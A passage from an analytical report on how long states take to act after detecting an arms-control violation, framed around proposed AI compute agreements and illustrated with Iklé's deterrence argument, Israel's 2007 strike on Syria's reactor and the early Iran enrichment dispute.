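# Delays between detecting a rival's violation and acting against it

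## The stages between a violation and a response

Under a proposed AI exposure agreement, rival states would keep the large data centres where they train and run their most capable AI systems visible to each other and vulnerable to attack or shutdown. They would not harden or hide these sites, or disperse the computing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's 2025 proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) rests on a similar threat, in which states deter bids for AI dominance by standing ready to sabotage them. Timing matters because once a state has moved enough of its computing under a mountain, or a hidden site has produced a decisive lead, its rival can no longer do much about it. Before then, the rival has to notice the violation, become sure of it, decide what to do and act.

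The closest evidence on how long a response takes comes from older disputes over nuclear weapons and missiles, in which governments often detected a rival's violation and then took months or years to act. Stability might therefore depend more on how fast states respond to a violation than on how fast they detect it. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) observe in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that writers on arms control tend to treat cheating as a problem of verification and say much less about how to respond once it is detected.

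### Iklé's argument

While Washington was debating a nuclear test ban, the American strategist Fred Iklé took up the neglected question of what happens after a violation is detected. His RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), examined the likelihood that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless he also fears consequences that outweigh his gains. Iklé's *After Detection—What?* (1961) brought the argument to a wider public in *Foreign Affairs*. In its central passage, quoted by the defence analyst Brad Roberts (2001) in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé accepted that inspectors might make detection very probable, but wrote that a state would still cheat if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

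A state that has secretly resumed banned tests might discourage a reaction by hinting at war, so that the injured government never quite decides whether to act. If sanctions come, the state might circumvent them through a friendly neighbour, or absorb them because it has judged the weapon worth the harm they cause. Speed is only part of the problem. A penalty that the violator can easily bear fails even if it is prompt, so a slow response that failed might have failed even if it had come sooner.

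According to Roberts, Iklé doubted that most of the available penalties would be effective. He thought people would forget a violation too soon for world opinion to do lasting damage, and he expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also recognized that an injured government might let the matter drop because its long-term policies could look more promising than punishing an evasion already accomplished. He thought sanctions would probably need the backing of military measures, which he divided into restorative and punitive ones.

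Restorative measures return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. For example, if one side tests in secret, the other resumes testing too. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent, and summed up the cheater's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If *G* is the value of undetected cheating and *p* is the chance of detection, a violator who faces only restoration expects to gain (1 − *p*)*G*. Better inspection reduces this gain, but it stays positive for every *p* below 1. Adding a punishment worth *P* changes the expected gain to (1 − *p*)*G* − *pP*, so at a 90% chance of detection, a punishment one-ninth as large as *G* is enough to cancel it. These calculations assume that restoration is immediate and complete. If it takes two years, the violator keeps the gain for two years even when detection is certain.

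Punitive measures go beyond restoration. In Iklé's scheme, the injured state takes the violation as evidence of hostile intent, gives up on negotiated restraint and spends more on arms than it would have without the violation. The violator then risks ending up worse off in the long run, even if it gained at first. To make the threat believable, the injured state must show that it is ready to accept both a heavier economic burden for defence and the risk of a sharper arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice".

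A punitive build-up takes years, so it deters a violator only if the other side can still compete after the violator's early gains. If those gains can't be reversed, the build-up comes too late, and the injured state is left with whatever it can do quickly. Iklé was writing about a test ban, where a few secret explosions would seldom be decisive. The proposals for AI assume that being first matters much more.

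Forty years later, Roberts asked whether Iklé's pessimism still held. Much had changed in the enforcers' favour. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with standing bodies to handle complaints. The UN Security Council had become the final arbiter for several treaties, and governments had learned something about designing sanctions. Military options had also widened. Iklé wrote under the threat of mutual nuclear destruction, which ruled out punitive attack. The worst violators of the 1990s, however, were Iraq and North Korea, and Roberts thought pre-emptive strikes against them were at least conceivable.

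Other changes made a response harder to organise. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian states had shown little in Iraq's. Allies had learned to distrust American evidence, and sometimes found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in a penalty. Roberts found few examples of restored compliance except where the violating regime had itself changed, as in Russia. He concluded that the problem had changed "hardly at all", even though its context had changed fundamentally.

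Koch and colleagues' longer record fits that verdict. They studied Germany under the Versailles Treaty, a Soviet radar, Iraq and North Korea, and found that enforcers deterred none of the violations and resolved only one peacefully. They concede that the sample is skewed, because they picked cases of cheating and successful deterrence leaves little trace. The four cases do support the narrower claim that a serious chance of detection is not enough by itself to deter cheating.

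### Six stages and one condition

Amy Woolf's 2011 report for the US Congress, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, divides verification into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. The first four come before a government concludes that the other side has cheated, and resolution covers everything afterwards. Timing a response requires dividing the later part more finely. A workable sequence is first signal, confirmation, decision, preparation, execution and effect.

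A first signal is any observation that might indicate a violation, such as a satellite image or a defector's story. Most signals have innocent explanations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defined a "discrepancy" in its 2001 *Safeguards Glossary* as an inconsistency in the records or between the records and what inspectors observe. A discrepancy involving roughly enough material for a bomb is a possible "anomaly", a category that also covers broken seals and refused access. Staff have to investigate every alarm, so the agency usually sets its statistical tests to wrongly indicate missing material no more than 5% of the time.

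Confirmation comes when the government that would have to respond accepts the finding. Woolf describes this evaluation as "essentially a political, rather than technical, process" in which leaders judge whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation and whether it matters. A government that fears the consequences can delay confirmation for a long time by asking for more evidence.

Decision is the choice of a response. Preparation is whatever must be done before that response can start, such as moving forces or winning votes for sanctions. Execution is the strike, embargo or shutdown itself, and effect is when the violator loses what it was gaining. Execution and effect may be hours apart for an air strike and years apart for sanctions. A government can prepare before it decides, or even before any violation has occurred. Koch and colleagues urge the United States to work out likely violations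 and its responses to them before it enters an agreement, though they admit that a government may not want others to know it is planning for a partner's cheating.

Four quantities follow from this sequence.

- Detection delay (*D*) is the time from the start of a violation to a finding that the other side's government accepts as established.
- Response delay (*R*) is the time from that finding until an answer takes effect, and so includes decision, preparation and execution.
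- Breakout time (*B*) is the time a violator needs, from the start of the violation, to reach a position that the other side can no longer reverse or match.
- The response window is *B* − *R*, the time within which a finding must arrive to be of use.

A response is timely if *D* + *R* < *B*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same condition to a pause in AI development, replacing breakout time with the time a lagging state needs to catch up. Suppose a violator needs twelve months to catch up and its rival needs nine months to respond. That leaves three months to prove the violation, so an inspectorate that takes four fails, however good its work. If the rival cuts its response time to five months, the inspectorate has seven months and succeeds.

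The condition gives equal weight to detection and response, so saving a month on either has the same value. If either *D* or *R* alone exceeds *B*, shortening the other cannot help. If response time matters more in practice, it must be because response delays are in fact different, perhaps longer than detection delays, less predictable, or easier for the violator to influence. Iklé's worry is the last of these, since a violator that discourages a reaction lengthens *R*. In the extreme case, the injured government never acts and *R* has no end. This case fits the claim that response was too slow, but faster procedures would not have helped because the government was unwilling to act.

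### When detection happens

The date that separates *D* from *R* is harder to fix than the definitions suggest. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could place early-warning radars for ballistic missiles only on the edge of their own territory, facing outward. Koch and colleagues recount that the United States discovered in 1983 that the Soviets had for some time been building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing the wrong way. The Soviet government refused to admit a violation until the autumn of 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev told President Bush that the Soviet Union would destroy the radar and the Soviet foreign minister publicly called it a clear breach of the treaty.

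The radar was discovered in 1983, but the violation was not beyond dispute until 1989. Dating detection to 1989 instead of 1983 moves six years from the response delay to the detection delay and reverses the lesson about what went wrong. The sensible date is when Washington accepted the finding, because Washington had to act. That choice is easy only because the treaty had two parties. America's allies doubted that the radar was a serious violation, and Koch and colleagues think it extremely doubtful that the allies would have held out for its destruction if they had been parties. In an agreement among several states, a violation is confirmed only when every government whose help is indispensable has accepted the evidence.

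The radar is also a fair test of Iklé's argument. When the two states signed the treaty, such a radar seemed very unlikely because detection seemed almost certain. The Soviets built it anyway. Koch and colleagues think the Soviets assumed they could tolerate the American response.

### Two official standards

Governments and inspectorates have twice tried to say how soon a violation must be detected. The first attempt is the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Thomas Cochran quotes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). Its objectives are "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Iklé had attacked the assumption that this risk deters.

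To quantify "timely", the agency's advisers started with conversion time, the time a state needs to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is deliberately severe. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary, it assumes the state has already built every facility it needs, tested its processes and finished all the non-nuclear parts. It excludes the time needed to move the material to the plant and assemble the weapon. A "significant quantity" is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The detection goals in the 2001 edition range from one month to one year, depending on the material.

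| Diverted material | Conversion time | Detection goal | Time left for a response if inspectors only just meet the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | None: the parts have been ready for about three weeks |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | None: ready for roughly one to three weeks |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | None: ready for up to two months |
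| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year | None: ready for up to nine months |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. It shows the worst case, since inspectors may arrive well before the deadline and most states are far less prepared than the estimate assumes. But the standard allots the whole breakout time to detection and none to a response. In 2022, the IAEA defined detection time as the time available for detecting a step on the path to a weapon, for example "from diversion until the end of the path".

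Cochran, a long-standing critic of the agency's figures, accepted in a draft conference paper that 7–10 days was a realistic time for making metal into bomb parts. By his estimate, Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He thought the one-month goal was too long to catch a state before it finished, but too short for diplomatic pressure to work. He argued that a month was not enough time for the agency's staff to write their report and its Board to refer the matter to the Security Council. But the advisers who proposed the numbers in 1977 offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as a timetable for governments. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported disagreement within the profession over how to define timeliness and how much of it safeguards needed.

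Woolf explains that in the 1970s US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration thought this too lax, because the Soviets might also cheat in small ways that did political harm. Its replacement, "effective verification", also covered violations that might call for a political response. In testimony, the two tests differed little. Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that the Soviets could not deploy a meaningful force of banned intermediate-range missiles for any period without a very real prospect that the United States would "get some indication thereof". Several stages come between such a first indication and a response.

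Judging whether a violation would be detected "in time to respond" requires an estimate of how long the response takes, and Woolf includes no such figure in either test. She says explicitly that assessing a treaty as verifiable does not establish whether the United States "can or would respond". Critics during the Cold War argued that closer monitoring could not rescue the treaties if Washington lacked the means or the will to respond. In the terms used above, they believed that the response window was already closed. Donald Rumsfeld took nearly the opposite position on the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which had no verification provisions. He argued that the United States no longer sized its forces against Russia's, so it would have no reason to answer a Russian violation by increasing its own forces, and the speed of detection hardly mattered.

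### The five dates

Since neither standard supplies a figure for *R*, it has to come from what governments have actually done. Five dates are needed for each case:

1. First signal: the earliest observation that someone on the responding side could have read as a violation, whether or not anyone did so at the time.
2. Confirmation: the day on which the responding government accepted the finding as established. Where several governments had to agree, the last of them sets the date.
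3. Decision: the choice of a particular answer, as distinct from a resolution to study the options.
4. Action: the day on which the answer began. If its effect came much later, as with most sanctions, the later date counts towards the response delay.
5. Out of reach: the point at which the violator would have held a position that the other side could no longer reverse or match. Where a response succeeded, this date never arrived and is somebody's estimate, often an interested party's.

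The list omits the start of the violation because outsiders seldom learn reliably when it was. The condition can be stated without that date. If *D* + *R* must be less than *B*, then *R* must be less than *B* − *D*, which is the time from confirmation until the violator is out of reach.

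## Syria's reactor, 2004–2007: six months from proof to strike

Just after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria had nearly finished building in secret near al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. Syria belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its safeguards agreement required it to tell the IAEA about any reactor it planned to build, but it did not report this one. Israel had obtained photographs of the reactor's interior six months before the strike, so the response delay is unusually easy to measure, and participants have since described most of what happened during it.

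The reactor closely resembled the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea produced plutonium for its weapons. A reactor of this type runs on natural uranium and turns part of it into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant must then separate chemically from the spent fuel. American intelligence had found no such plant in Syria, and officials in Washington gave this great weight.

### From the first hints to the photographs

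Seven months after the strike, American officials told reporters what they had known and when, in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They thought Syria had started construction in 2001, after several years of contact with North Korean nuclear personnel. By 2003 they judged that these contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they did not know where the work was taking place. Information from 2005 pointed to the Deir ez-Zor region, and a search of satellite images found a large unexplained building near the Euphrates. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA in 2007, said in an interview for Ynet's *Ex-CIA director* that, according to his notes, the government's mapping agency had found the site earlier, in 2004, and marked it "enigmatic".

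Syria had hidden the reactor well. Its builders put thin outer walls and a false roof around the reactor hall so its outline no longer resembled Yongbyon's, and they piped cooling water from the river to an underground tank. Muhammad Suleiman, the general in charge, avoided telephones and computers. He sent his orders in wax-sealed envelopes by motorcycle courier, and even the Syrian chief of staff didn't know about the project, according to Ynet.

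The Israeli military admitted the strike only in March 2018. According to its statement, reported for the Associated Press by Heller (2018) in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, it first received information about foreign experts at Deir ez-Zor in late 2004. It learned only later that they were North Koreans building a reactor. Wertman (2022), who interviewed the prime minister, the defence minister and several of the commanders, gives the fullest account of the Israeli side in *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor*. He writes that military intelligence noticed the building in the summer of 2006 and by 1 November had concluded that it probably had a nuclear purpose. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, dismissed this because he thought Syria lacked the skill to build a reactor and could not have built one without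 Israel noticing. Amos Yadlin, then chief of military intelligence, recalled in Shoval and Limor (2018), *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site*, that Mossad operations around the world had found nothing and that many colleagues considered the search a waste of resources.

Yadlin persisted, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert authorized one more operation. In early March 2007, Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was out, and copied material from his computer. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) describes about three dozen colour photographs taken inside the building, with North Korean workers in view. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* placed the theft in London, but Wertman agrees with Makovsky that it happened in Vienna. The theft came more than two years after Israel received its first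 information and four months after military intelligence guessed correctly.

### Why start-up was the deadline

Bombing a running reactor would have released radioactive material beside the Euphrates, which flows into Iraq. Israel's atomic energy commission estimated that the contamination would endanger millions of people, according to Wertman. Yadlin said everyone understood that the opportunity to strike would end when the reactor became operational, and Shoval and Limor report that Israel based the date of the strike on the pace of construction. The military recommended acting no later than September or October, partly because it wanted to fight before winter if the strike led to war.

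Estimates of how close Syria's reactor was to start-up on the night of the strike range from ready to almost four months away. Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August 2007. American analysts could then see no outside work left to do and concluded that Syria could start the reactor at any time, though weeks to months of testing were likely. The Israeli military's 2018 statement gave the end of 2007 as the planned start-up date. Olmert had told President George W. Bush in the spring that the reactor had to be gone by late August or early September.

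The shortest estimates deserve some caution, because Olmert was arguing for a prompt attack. By the end of August he had also heard that soil Israeli commandos collected at the site contained traces of uranium, which Israeli officials took as a sign that the reactor would soon start up. But the officials at the American *Background Briefing* said Syria had not yet loaded any fuel, and they could not say where the fuel would have come from.

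Ehud Barak, who became Israel's defence minister in mid-June, thought start-up would add to the drawbacks of a strike but not rule one out. He argued that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the river. He also claimed that Israel would have bombed the reactor even if it had discovered it only once it was running. Olmert conceded that it might have, but said the world would then have condemned Israel for failing to act before the reactor started up.

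Even after starting the reactor, Syria would still have had to irradiate the fuel, extract the plutonium and build a weapon before it had a bomb. Spector and Cohen, in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, judged that Syria was "unquestionably some time away" even from producing the plutonium. The breakout time therefore depended partly on how much contamination Israel was prepared to cause.

### How the six months passed

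According to Makovsky, Dagan showed Olmert the photographs on 8 March 2007. Wertman gives the date as 13 March, which is safer because Olmert himself recalled the middle of the month in Ynet's *Olmert*, an interview about the operation. The strike came 177 days after 13 March. That period had three stages, and military preparation continued through all of them.

Confirmation took up part of the first period, which lasted about 36 days. Olmert asked a small team under Yaakov Amidror, a former head of research in military intelligence, to check the material. The team concluded that the building was a reactor and that Israel should destroy it without delay. Olmert says that within moments of hearing the news he had decided to destroy it. Israel had set a precedent in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced that every future Israeli government would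 do the same in similar circumstances. Amir Peretz, Barak's predecessor as defence minister, told The Jerusalem Post, in *After a decade Israel admits*, that at his first meeting on the subject, in April, he ordered that all options for destroying the reactor be prepared.

Israel spent the next 86 days, almost half the total, trying to get the United States to act. Peretz informed Robert Gates, the US secretary of defence, on 18 April, and at about the same time Dagan took the photographs to Hayden and the White House. Olmert told the Americans before he told most of his own ministers because he thought the security cabinet was more likely to leak. He wanted American bombers to destroy the reactor because he thought Syria would be less likely to retaliate against the United States and Iran would draw a lesson from the strike. Most of Israel's general staff thought Israel should act alone.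 Bush had the evidence checked, which took about two months, and discussed it with his advisers on 17 June. Olmert pressed him in person two days later, and on 13 July Bush telephoned to refuse.

Accounts differ on the date of that call. Doran, in *Red Light, Green Light*, a review of Yaakov Katz's book on the strike, puts it in early July, while Shoval and Limor put it late in the month. *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*, in the Times of Israel, relays a television report that dates the call to 6 September. That is hardly possible, since the bombs fell in the first hour of that day. Makovsky and Wertman both give 13 July, and Wertman cites both leaders' memoirs for the call.

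Bush offered diplomacy instead. He proposed to make the reactor public and demand that Syria dismantle it. In Makovsky's account, the five permanent members of the Security Council would supervise the dismantling. Olmert expected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to stall until the reactor was running. A public demand would also have deprived Israel of surprise. Elliott Abrams, a deputy national security adviser to Bush, asked what would then stop Assad from putting a kindergarten or anti-aircraft weapons near the site. Olmert told Bush that Israel would act alone. According to Doran, Bush answered, "We will not get in your way." Officials at the American *Background Briefing* insisted that Israel had neither asked for nor received a green light.

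A dispute between Olmert and Barak took up most of the remaining 55 days. Both wanted to destroy the reactor but disagreed about when. Barak told Wertman that the military had shown him two inadequate plans. One was discreet enough to avoid retaliation but might leave the reactor standing, and the other was sure to destroy it but likely to start a war. He sent the planners back to work. He told other ministers that he feared a repeat of the 2006 war against Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied with Syria, and wanted the northern command to have time to prepare.

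Olmert suspected Barak of a different motive. A commission of inquiry into the 2006 war was due to publish its final report around the end of the year, and Olmert thought Barak hoped to see him resign over it and then take credit for the strike. Yadlin shared the suspicion. Eliezer Shkedi, the air force commander, found it hard to believe that a former prime minister and chief of staff would behave that way over an existential threat. At a security cabinet meeting on 1 August, Barak ordered a general to stop reading out the military's recommendation to attack as soon as possible, but Olmert took the general's notes and read them himself. Isaac Herzog, a minister who attended the meetings, thought the cabinet made up its mind at the next one, on 8 August.

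Accounts differ on how much of this time the military needed. In early June, before Barak took office, Shkedi and Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, had reported that their forces were ready both to strike and to fight a war. If they were right, preparation took less than three months and politics took up the other three. But Ashkenazi later recalled worrying that the secret would come out "at a time when we were not ready for war". The army spent the summer acquiring equipment and training its combat units, on the pretext of correcting the failings of 2006. The strike that Israel carried out met both of Barak's requirements, so some of the delay may have led to a better plan. Olmert describes the whole six months, including the talks with Washington, as preparation.

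Shkedi presented the plan for the strike on 31 August. On 4 September the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist was asking about a reactor in Syria. The security cabinet met the next day, fearing that the secret was about to get out, and voted to strike, with one abstention. It left the timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni, and the three approved an attack for that night. Eight aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives and destroyed the reactor less than a day after the cabinet's vote. The aircraft were all F-15s according to the military's statement, and a mixture of F-15s and F-16s according to Makovsky.

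### What the Americans were sure of

In April, Bush had ordered Hayden to be sure and to prevent leaks. Hayden found the two orders hard to reconcile, because to be sure he had to show the evidence to more people. His analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the Israeli photographs to those in satellite images, and built a three-dimensional computer model of the building. They had doubts about one picture, in which someone might have altered the writing on a truck. Hayden also had a "red team" of analysts who were new to the case argue that the building was something else. They reported that if it was not a reactor, it must be a fake one.

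On 17 June Hayden presented four findings. The officials at the *Background Briefing* later attached these levels of confidence to them:

- The building was a nuclear reactor: high.
- Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade: high.
- North Korea was helping to build this reactor: medium at the time, and higher after the strike.
- The reactor was part of a weapons programme: low.

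The agencies told Bush they believed Syria had a weapons programme, because the reactor was not connected to a power grid and was poorly suited to research. They gave this finding "low confidence" because they had inferred it without finding a reprocessing plant or a group working on a warhead.

Bush was unwilling to attack on an inference after the United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. In his memoir, which Makovsky quotes, Bush says he told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies declared that the state had a weapons programme. Hayden recalls that Bush concluded from the four findings that there was "not imminent danger". Hayden felt that the administration had "used up all of our preemptive attack chips".

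Participants dispute how far the agencies meant to produce this result. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden had deliberately stressed the low confidence to discourage an attack. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011), Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who had all taken part in the deliberations, rejected Woodward's history as "revisionist and misleading". *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013), a Brookings Institution commentary, is closer to Woodward's account and describes a president constrained by an intelligence community that would not cooperate with another major military operation based mainly on its own data.

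Iraq only partly explains the refusal. Gates and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, feared that a strike would set off a regional war. Rice had also lost faith in Israel's military judgement in 2006, and she wanted to protect negotiations with North Korea and a coming Middle East peace conference. These objections would have stood even if Hayden had been certain about the weapons. Only Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American attack. But the Iraq error did raise the standard of proof. By June the United States had established that Syria was secretly building a reactor, which was already a violation, but its president also wanted proof of a weapons programme, which the United States never obtained.

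Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, argued in *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) that the missing plant should not have reassured anyone, because the agencies might not have known where it was. He cited a 1978 report by the US General Accounting Office on how quickly and secretly a state could build one. He also argued that if there was a time to strike, it was before start-up, and that waiting risked letting the reactor run. The agencies' own record supports his first point. They had held images of the reactor building for perhaps three years without recognising it, so their failure to find a second hidden site was weak evidence that none existed.

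American policy was less relaxed than this criticism suggests. The CIA's specialists later had a commemorative coin made with the motto "No core, no war", which Lewis himself says meant keeping the reactor from operating and avoiding a wider conflict. Under the plan that Hayden says the agencies preferred, Syria would have had only days or weeks to start dismantling the reactor, and the United States would have attacked at once if it refused. The plan might have worked in time, but if Assad refused, Bush would have had to carry out the same attack he had just said he could not justify. Lewis wondered whether officials had an undisclosed reason for patience, such as a belief that Syria had no prospect of obtaining fuel.

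### Secrecy after the strike

Israeli planners expected Assad not to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. He could not admit what he had lost without admitting the violation, which he had hidden even from Russia. Psychologists who advised the military recommended leaving him a "zone of denial" by keeping the operation small and not claiming credit for it. Dagan made the same argument to Hayden in the spring. The CIA's analysts disagreed. Assad had withdrawn his troops from Lebanon under foreign pressure in 2005, and they thought he would go to war rather than look weak a second time.

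Assad did not retaliate. Syria announced that its air defences had driven off Israeli aircraft and that the aircraft had dropped munitions on empty land. Assad later told the BBC that the Israelis had hit an unused military building. Syrian crews blew up what was left of the reactor on 10 October and built a new structure over the site. Israel censored its own press and asked Egypt and Jordan to say nothing. In Washington, Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Rice successfully argued for silence, and the administration kept quiet until the briefings of April 2008. Hayden has since said that Dagan was right about Assad and that his own analysts were wrong.

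A single case cannot establish that deniability restrained Syria. Assad had also stayed out of the 2006 war, and he might not have retaliated against an openly acknowledged attack either. Still, both Israel and the United States acted on the theory that deniability would restrain him, and Syria behaved as expected. Even after the American disclosure, Assad maintained his denial and called the target "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

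The need for secrecy also limited how long Israel could wait. By Olmert's count, 2,500 Israelis had signed non-disclosure agreements before the strike, and any of them could have accidentally alerted Syria. The journalist's question in September nearly alerted it. Seeking agreement for longer, at home or with Washington, would have meant telling more people.

Other governments hardly protested. North Korea was the only state to condemn the strike. No Arab government commented, and the Security Council never debated it, even after the Americans had published their evidence. Spector and Cohen compare this with the reaction to Israel's attack on Osirak in 1981, when the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, the General Assembly did so by 109 votes to 2, and the United States suspended deliveries of fighter aircraft for two months. The clearest complaint about the Syrian strike came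 from Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general of the IAEA, who regretted that Israel and the United States had withheld their information from the agency and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

Spector and Cohen doubt that the silence amounted to approval. Governments had little official information for the first seven months, and Syria had few friends in the region. Iraq's reactor had been declared and under inspection, whereas Syria had hidden its own. They also think other states had lost confidence in the official procedure after watching Iran defy the IAEA and two Security Council resolutions. Israel had reason to expect similar defiance from Syria. Syria admitted inspectors for one visit in June 2008, after it had cleared the site, but they still found particles of processed uranium. The IAEA declared Syria in breach of its obligations in June 2011,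 nearly four years after the strike. The IAEA would have worked faster with an intact reactor to inspect and the photographs in hand, but it would have had only months.

### Fast response or late detection

| | Date | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | Late 2004 | American agencies had vaguer hints from 2001 |
| Confirmation | Mid-March 2007, by Israel | The United States accepted by June that it was a reactor, but not that it was for weapons |
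| Decision | 5 September 2007 | Olmert says he made up his mind in March |
| Action | 6 September 2007 | Nothing important; the effect was immediate |
| Out of reach | Start-up, between September and the end of 2007 | Barak thought Israel could still strike afterwards |

Israel took 177 days to strike because it thought it had that long, and it could have acted a good deal sooner. Six months is not fast for a single air raid on a neighbouring country. Israel planned backwards from the reactor's expected start-up and used most of the time available, first to ask for American help and then to argue about the plan. If the photographs had arrived in July, it might have skipped the appeal to Washington and still struck in September. The speed of the response may still have decided the outcome, because four more months of delay would probably have carried Israel past start-up, and Bush's diplomatic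 route could easily have taken that long.

The other reading, that late detection left almost no margin, fits the timeline better. Syria had been building for about six years when Israel obtained proof, so roughly nine-tenths of the time between the start of construction and the expected start-up had passed. Several Israeli intelligence officers told Harel and Benn, in *No Longer a Secret*, that this was the country's worst intelligence failure since the surprise attack of 1973. The margin may have been larger if Syria really planned to start the reactor only at the end of the year. Still, the pressure was real, and some of it was avoidable. If the Mossad had believed the assessment of November 2006 and obtained the photographs that month, Israel would have had about ten months instead of six. Bush could then have tried his ultimatum with time left for a strike if it failed.

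The case was urgent because the reactor was detected late, and a faster procedure for responding would have made it little less so. But Israel and the United States had the same photographs from April onwards, and only Israel was prepared to bomb the reactor without proof of a weapons programme. If Olmert had refused to act unless Bush did, stopping the reactor would have depended on Assad giving in to an ultimatum before he had fuel to load.

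## Iran's hidden enrichment sites, 2002–2010: four years from disclosure to sanctions

Syria's reactor was almost finished when Israel obtained proof of it, but Iran's first enrichment plant was exposed before any uranium had gone into its centrifuges. The governments that wanted to stop it therefore had years to respond. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, described an undeclared nuclear site at Natanz, in central Iran. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, 52 months later.

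Natanz was to house gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas to concentrate uranium-235. Engineers connect the centrifuges in groups called cascades, each with 164 machines in Iran's standard design. Uranium enriched to a few per cent fuels power stations, and uranium enriched to about 90% can be used in bombs. The same machines can make both, but Iran insisted it wanted only fuel.

Some of the delay over Natanz was meant to gather evidence or win allies, and some came from indecision. The two were not always easy to tell apart, though only a government that is delaying for a purpose can say what it is waiting for and what it will do when it gets it.

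### Establishing a breach, August 2002 to November 2003

The exiles' credibility was in doubt because the State Department listed their group as a terrorist organization (Congressional Research Service, 2003) and, The Christian Science Monitor reports, many people believed Israeli intelligence had supplied their evidence. But commercial satellite photographs confirmed the site that December, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones*.

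The IAEA and its 35-member Board of Governors had to act next, and they needed access. ElBaradei, the agency's director general, agreed with Iran that he would visit in October 2002, but the visit did not take place until February 2003. His findings appear in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of many reports with that title. Iran was building a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with just over 100 casings in place, and another plant for more than 50,000. An American official told the Arms Control Association that ElBaradei had seen about 164 centrifuges already operating in a cascade. The IAEA's lower figure is more credible, because Iran was still finishing its first 164-centrifuge cascade in October 2003.

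Even then, it was unclear whether Iran had broken any rule by building the plant. Iran had to report a new facility only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) pointed out that if no uranium had gone through the centrifuges, Iran's silence about Natanz was not a violation. In February 2003, Iran agreed instead to report new facilities as soon as it decided to build them.

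Inspectors therefore had to look for undeclared material. A supplier state had recently confirmed sending Iran about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991, and Iran admitted that it had never reported them. The centrifuges took longer to investigate. Iran claimed to have developed them without any uranium. However, it did not let inspectors take samples at a Tehran workshop, the Kalaye Electric Company, until August, after it had renovated part of the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Inspectors had also found that 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride was missing, which Iran blamed on leaking valves. In October, Iran admitted using the missing gas to test centrifuges at the workshop.

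The IAEA's November 2003 report concluded that Iran had repeatedly breached its safeguards agreement. By then, Iran had acknowledged working on centrifuges for 18 years and separating a small amount of plutonium. The agency had so far found no evidence linking this work to a weapons programme.

The case against Iran was built during these fifteen months, and Iran's obstruction accounts for much of the time. Hassan Rouhani, who took charge of Iran's nuclear diplomacy in the autumn of 2003, suggested another cause. His *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (2005) argues that Washington set the matter aside while it prepared to invade Iraq and returned to it after occupying the country. He was guessing at an opponent's motives, but the dates fit, since the Board first formally discussed Iran's case in June 2003.

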